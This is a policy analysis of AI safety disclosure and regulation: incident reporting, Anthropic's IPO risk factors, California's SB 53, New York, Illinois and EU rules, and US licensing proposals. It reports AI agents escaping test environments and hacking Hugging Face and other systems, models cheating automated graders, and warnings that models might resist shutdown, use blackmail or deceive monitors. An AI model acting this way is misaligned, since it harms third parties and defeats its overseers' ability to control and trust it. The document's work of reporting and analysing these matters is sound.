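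The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Information Age says the affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

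Albanese complained mostly about the delay and the inbox, while his deputy called the incident itself "utterly unacceptable". An earlier telephone call to the right official would have resolved Albanese's complaint but not his deputy's. Cruise also got into trouble both for what its car did and for how the company reported it.

Disclosing incidents promptly has not kept regulators away either. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the summer's hacks, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as soon as December. Officially, it has only sent questions and is still assessing the answers. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc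 (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, but that legal experts doubt the law extends that far.

If the Commission opens proceedings, it will be investigating two companies that reported themselves. A third developer whose unread logs contain similar incidents might decide not to read them. Regulators in other industries have found ways to avoid this problem. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI regulator could treat early reports more leniently and save its heaviest penalties for concealment.

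Outside testing also makes silence riskier for developers, who have less to gain by hiding incidents they expect others to find. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as part of a set of findings about models trying to break into other people's systems during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

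The disclosures had some safety benefits, though mostly for people other than the company that published. Without OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic might have taken longer to search its transcripts and find its own incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used the published evidence to suggest a cause, that automated graders had rewarded earlier models for cheating the graders missed. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and tests, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. It might have made these changes without telling anyone, but other developers would then have had less chance to learn from them.

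### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic had to write about its risks for a different audience, investors. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must describe in its prospectus the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading or leaves out something the law requires.

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page filing to risk factors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its filing earlier in the year. Anthropic told investors that highly capable AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with great autonomy. It wrote that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that a model helping to build its successor could pass on faults that are "difficult to detect or remediate". It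 also wrote that AI might advance faster than the company's ability to test new models.

It also admitted that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement calls that it might get wrong. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, one of the warnings was that safeguards could be "inadvertently disabled". Readers of the August risk report knew that this had already happened on the contractor platforms.

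The length of the risk section is not good evidence of candour. A warning is easy to add to a prospectus and may defeat a later lawsuit, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The law also protects investors rather than the public, so a catastrophe belongs in the document because it might hurt the business. Anthropic did not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was or argue that the risk was acceptable, as it would in a safety case.

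Critics objected to the prospectus for different reasons. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. thezvi thought the company had played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. He also inferred from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

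If thezvi is right, Anthropic wanted to look as much like a normal company as it could when it was asking investors for money. That would count somewhat against the charge that talk of catastrophe is marketing, at least towards investors.

### What revenue and share prices can show

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock market debut. The shares closed 17.1% higher on their first day, 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

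Investors' stated doubts were mostly commercial. One fund manager told Newsweek that the price was too high given the uncertainty about the market's size and Anthropic's protection from competitors (Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Others worried about new regulation and growing public hostility to AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut that to about $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The Paypers does not link either cut to the 93 pages of risks, but the filing came out around the same time as the briefing and may have contributed.

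Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period it published more about its risks than its competitors did. This doesn't show that openness increased its revenue, because Anthropic also built some of the best models in a market that was growing extremely fast. OpenAI, which publishes less of its safety reasoning, told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. At the time, it was disclosing a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June even though xAI's safety work received an F, but most of its investors were probably more interested in its rockets and satellites.

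These figures show that a developer can publish alarming things about its products and still attract customers and capital. But nobody knows how the same company would have done if it had kept quiet, so the figures don't show that it gained anything by publishing.

Share prices are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If investors saw an extra 1% chance of an accident destroying the company, the shares should fall by about 1%, whether the accident killed nobody or a million people. Anthropic's shares moved by much more than 1% on their first day, for reasons unrelated to safety.

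Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers can compare their price movements with those of similar companies' shares on days when Anthropic publishes bad news. A sharp fall would suggest that investors had learned of a cost they hadn't expected. Little movement could mean that the news was harmless, or only that shareholders expected somebody else to bear the harm.

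## Laws that require AI developers to publish safety documents

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety documents about catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union asks for a fuller document that stays mostly confidential. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval of its safety argument before releasing a model.

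### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

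A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't specify what the framework must say on each topic. For example, a developer must describe how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but it can choose the threshold itself.

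The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day of release. Much of the report is basic information, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement, and Calder's volunteer study might take up one paragraph of it.

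Some information goes only to the state. A developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish anonymised figures on incidents once a year, starting in 2027.

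Under SB 53, developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But they don't have to send that text to the state, so no official routinely checks the redactions.

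The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. To penalise Anthropic for that, the state would have to show that the understatement was material to catastrophic risk, and a court would have to reject any defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

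Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much revenue every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

A developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. This is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating the models themselves, but it gives the state no power to refuse or delay a release. Suppose Calder estimated that Calder 3 had a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If its framework allowed that much risk, Calder could publish a summary and release the model the same day. If the framework didn't allow it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty after the release. An analysis for the California Legislature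 called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

### Incidents that SB 53 does not cover

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law did not apply to the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower law a mistake.

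The gap comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm that counts as a catastrophe, and nobody died at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This is closer to what happened, but the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer could reasonably decide that a serious break-in falls outside all four categories.

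In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted the state to expand the law's safeguards, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was already disclosing incidents voluntarily by then, so a wider duty to disclose would have been less of a burden for it than for a competitor that published nothing.

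### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing any model that they themselves determined created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such bar. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

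The ban would probably have been hard to enforce, because a developer could avoid it by never determining that a risk was unreasonable. Still, employees who thought a model was too dangerous could have used the ban as a legal argument with their managers.

From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will impose nearly the same publication duties as SB 53. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The office could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident.

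New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is more like company registration than a reactor licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about safety. The developer also pays a share of the office's costs, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

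Illinois has a similar filing requirement from 1 January 2027, but its main innovation is a compulsory annual independent audit of frontier developers. It became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate date for release-day transparency reports, so these are presumably due from 2027, a year before the framework they are supposed to summarise.

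The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, although the developer may require this to happen on its own premises and without copying. The auditor reports any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's evaluator Faculty would be disqualified for belonging to a company that sells services built on Claude.

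The audit tests compliance with the company's own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. An auditor could give Calder a clean report for following a weak framework exactly. The audit might still have revealed that Anthropic's February risk report left out 50,000 contractors, since an auditor of internal controls could ask which platforms the filters ran on.

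Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

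Most leading Western developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet their legal duties. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. In the report, the developer has to explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, what safety margins it has left, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. The report also covers the tests, the safeguards and any work by outside evaluators. The developer has to consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful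 manipulation.

The Model Report is close to a safety case in content. It has a top claim, a stated scope and evidence, and the developer must update it when the justification no longer holds. It differs mainly in who judges the claim. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the model can go on sale before the Commission's AI Office accepts the report. The AI Office normally receives the report by release day, but a developer acting in good faith can send a short interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, when millions of people may already be using the model.

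The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The code doesn't require developers to publish the full report, and it requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European arrangement is closer to the offshore one than to California's, because officials can read the whole argument and the public mostly can't.

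The AI Office's powers are also stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.58 billion would be about $137 million. The Commission has not yet fined a developer under these powers, though it reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

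### One release under the four laws

Suppose Calder earned $2 billion last year, trained Calder 3 with more than 10^26 operations, and releases it in the United States and the EU on 1 March 2028. Calder has already published its safety framework on its website.

| Document | Recipient | Due | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that the model exceeds the EU threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or knowing that it will | The model's name on a list |
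| Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois | On file before Calder develops or releases the model there | Calder's name on a list |
| System card with risk summaries | The public | 1 March | All of it except redactions |
| Model Report | EU AI Office | 1 March, or an interim version then and the rest by 22 March | At most a summary |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York and Illinois | Every three months, or on another schedule | Nothing |
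| Audit report | The public and Illinois officials | Once a year, within 30 days of Calder receiving it | A summary and a redacted copy |

The volunteer study would appear in several of these documents at different lengths. The system card might state only that novices with Calder 3 did no better than novices with a search engine. Illinois law would call for that summary in a machine-readable format. The Model Report should also explain why sixty volunteers are enough to support Calder's claim, which is what an outside critic would most want to read.

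If Calder 3 then deceived its monitors in a way that met the states' definition of a critical safety incident, Calder would have 15 days to report it in California but only 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The EU code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Calder would probably write one report in time for the shortest deadline that applied and adapt it for the other jurisdictions.

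### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework for these laws, separate from their older voluntary policies. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and could go further than the law required.

A promise in a compliance framework is firmer in some ways than one in a voluntary policy. Breaking it can lead to a penalty, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. From 2028, an auditor will also check it. A voluntary policy has none of these protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause, and although it published its reasons, SB 53 did not require it to justify the change.

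The same rules give a company a reason to promise less. If Calder commits to reviewing every alert within 24 hours, one late review is a violation, whereas hardly any lapse would violate a commitment to "appropriate" monitoring. The laws set no minimum standard that would require Calder to do more, so its lawyers have an incentive to prefer the vaguer wording. This can leave gaps in what a company commits to. Nathan Calvin, for example, has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding requirements for internal deployment.

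The penalties are so small that lawyers may be cautious mostly because they fear bad publicity or other lawsuits. Moving a promise into a voluntary policy doesn't remove the legal risk, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company can weaken its voluntary policy, but it risks breaking the law if it falsely claims to follow it.

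A regulator could correct the incentive by setting minimum commitments, such as a deadline for reviewing alerts. New York's new office may be able to set some such commitments through its rules, though the act mainly gives it power over reporting.

### Alleged violations and the first state lawsuit

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "High". The group argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it believed this one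 couldn't. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, so whether a company has complied can depend on how it worded its own framework.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in California's first lawsuit over an AI developer's loss of control of its models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

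According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company's public assurances about secure testing and monitoring were misleading, because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet tested these allegations, but they show how a company's safety statements can be used as evidence against it even without a disclosure law.

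OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the California Attorney General's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned models and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

The older laws allow remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The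 total could be large, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh products.

California sued OpenAI despite having a lot of money at stake. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

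In its complaint, the state also disputes how open OpenAI has been. It says the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents in mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report them all, because it covers only incidents that meet its narrow definition.

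## Government permission to train or release AI models

California sued OpenAI about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a system of government permission, an official would decide earlier, before a company trained a model, let its staff use it or sold access to it. These systems differ mainly in who has to prove what.

### Who carries the burden of proof

If each model needs a licence, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, and can't train or release it until an official agrees. If the evidence is unclear, the developer has to wait. Britain regulates nuclear reactors this way.

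If the government only has the power to block a model, the developer can go ahead unless the government shows that the model is dangerous, so unclear evidence favours release. The government also has to learn of the danger in time, usually from documents the developer wrote.

A government can license evaluators instead of models. An evaluator has to prove it is competent and independent before it can review a developer's work. Its opinion may lead to a fine or an order, but the developer doesn't need a favourable opinion before releasing a model.

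Finally, a government can license the company, much as it licenses banks. The company would have to show that it has the staff, security and internal controls to handle dangerous models, and could then release them without seeking permission for each one. New York's disclosure statements, which contain nothing about safety, are not licences of this kind.

Real systems often combine these designs. ONR, for example, examines a nuclear company about as closely as its reactor.

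### China's filing system

China already has something close to a licence for each model, mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officially this is a filing, but in practice a company can't launch the service until the CAC accepts it.

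The company submits its safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also test the service. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

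A pass mark of 90% allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. Censors may be able to tolerate that, but it would be far too lenient for a risk where a single answer could help someone kill thousands of people.

The CAC publishes the name of each accepted service and the company behind it, but not the assessments. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the list has grown since. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. China's experience suggests that officials can process hundreds of applications, but it isn't evidence that they could judge a safety case about catastrophic risk.

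### Voluntary testing in the United States

American developers mostly submit models for government testing by agreement. The White House's voluntary testing framework supports an executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework and objected to the confidential process.

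In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to manage themselves through four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The internal controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

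A government that licensed companies might ask for much the same things, but it could also withdraw the licence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might later make sense.

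The US government has nevertheless halted models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing a model, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. Developers would have to take part in the tests, which is a much weaker condition than having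 to pass them.

### The US proposals compared

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*. In October, Politico reported that the company was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill (summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which he called an early outline.

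Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

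| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's five principles | Sanders–Casar bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger companies | Companies training models with over 10^25 operations, if their AI revenue or research spending is high enough | The most powerful models | Models at or near the frontier | Superintelligence and "precursor" systems |
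| Trigger for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a finding of significant risk | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | The ban itself |
| Evidence from the developer | Safety framework, release reports and yearly audit | Tests for four risks, system cards and six-monthly risk reports | Tests, safety plans and reports on new models | Risk assessments for training, internal use and release | None; no approval to apply for |
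| Who evaluates | Evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed, or an agency | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government or authorised outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Not reported |
| Who can block | The Secretary of Commerce | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government agency | Congress, through the ban |
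| Standard of proof | Written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Proof of one of four listed violations | Proof of imminent risk to the judge | Left open | Beyond reasonable doubt for a prison term |
| Public disclosure | Framework, release reports and redacted audits and assessments | Framework, system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews | Safety plans and reports on new models | Serious incidents, at least | Not reported |

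### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines licensed evaluators with a government power to block. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for its models' benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

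This differs from both a fixed limit and ALARP. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a risk that a nuclear regulator would consider intolerable. The evaluator would also have to estimate the benefits, which safety engineers are not specially trained to do.

The evaluator would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations. The bill largely leaves the rules on when the company must follow the recommendations to later regulations.

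An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the company about the problem and been ignored. This would give evaluators a reason to be strict. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, renewable on new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. That is about a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026, so the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more.

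The bill would also close a gap in SB 53 by counting any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the government within 72 hours.

### Anthropic's changing proposals

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the government to block or reverse a release if the model failed to meet high safety standards, under rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft maker has to prove its design safe before the aircraft can carry paying passengers.

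The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic released alongside that essay, is more cautious. It gives lawmakers several options for blocking models and several ways to limit that power. Under one limit, the agency would have to prove a listed violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and could not act on its own assessment of a risk.

Under the framework, a public risk report should also let an outsider reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Anthropic's August risk report arguably failed to meet this standard, because METR found that it understated the acceleration from automated research.

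The October draft would make blocking a model considerably harder. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the government would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as putting the June framework into practice. Much of it does, but the framework also allowed for action on "significant" risk, without requiring that the risk be imminent.

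Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws like SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would still let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California could probably have brought its case against OpenAI under it. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state courts from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The Next Web reported that after the criticism, Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

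By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than the draft offered. He now wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they comply, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

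Dario Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successor. If a developer produced a major new model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of that work for about half of those six months. Researchers could use the delay to study the new model. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay.

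His fifth principle comes closest to a licence for each model. It would let an agency stop a company from training or releasing a model above a certain level of ability if the company's safeguards didn't match that level. He doesn't settle whether the company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough or the agency would have to prove that they weren't. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar thinks this kind of regulation is too weak and wants a ban.

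### One ambiguous test under two systems

Suppose Calder trains a stronger model, Calder 4, and repeats its volunteer study with more people. Of 100 novices with a search engine, 20 write out the laboratory procedure correctly. Of 100 with Calder 4, 30 do. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.12

The true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to an improvement of 22 percentage points. Even if everyone agreed that an improvement of 15 points would count as serious help, the study couldn't show whether Calder 4 provides that much.

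Under a nuclear-style licence, Calder has to show that the improvement is below 15 points. It can't, so the regulator refuses permission for now. Calder could run a bigger study. If the success rates stayed the same, it would need about 570 people in each group to narrow the interval to between 5 and 15 points. It could also drop the inability argument and try to prove that its filters work. The regulator might let it sell Calder 4 to hospitals and universities first, as ONR lets a company build a reactor in stages.

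Under Anthropic's draft bill, Calder publishes the result and releases the model. An outside evaluator reviews the study and may be worried by it, but must alert the Commerce Department only if it finds an imminent risk. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge that a disaster was close. A study compatible with no effect would hardly persuade a judge of that. Even a clear improvement of 40 points might not be enough, because it wouldn't show that anyone was about to attempt an attack.

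The rules also affect what Calder tries to find out. A company has good reason to pay for the bigger study if it needs a licence, but much less if it can already sell its model, because the new result might hurt it. The draft bill would require Calder to test for serious risks, but probably not to keep testing until the answer was clear.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the bigger study takes four months, the wait costs Calder and its customers $500 million, and an attack would cost $500 billion. If the study would reveal the danger in time, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack in those four months is above:

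$500 million / $500 billion = 1 in 1,000

No judge would call a risk of 1 in 1,000 imminent, so a government that can block only imminent dangers will have to allow some models that a careful regulator would hold back because the possible harm is very large. Requiring a licence would delay harmless models more often, including some that could help to cure diseases.

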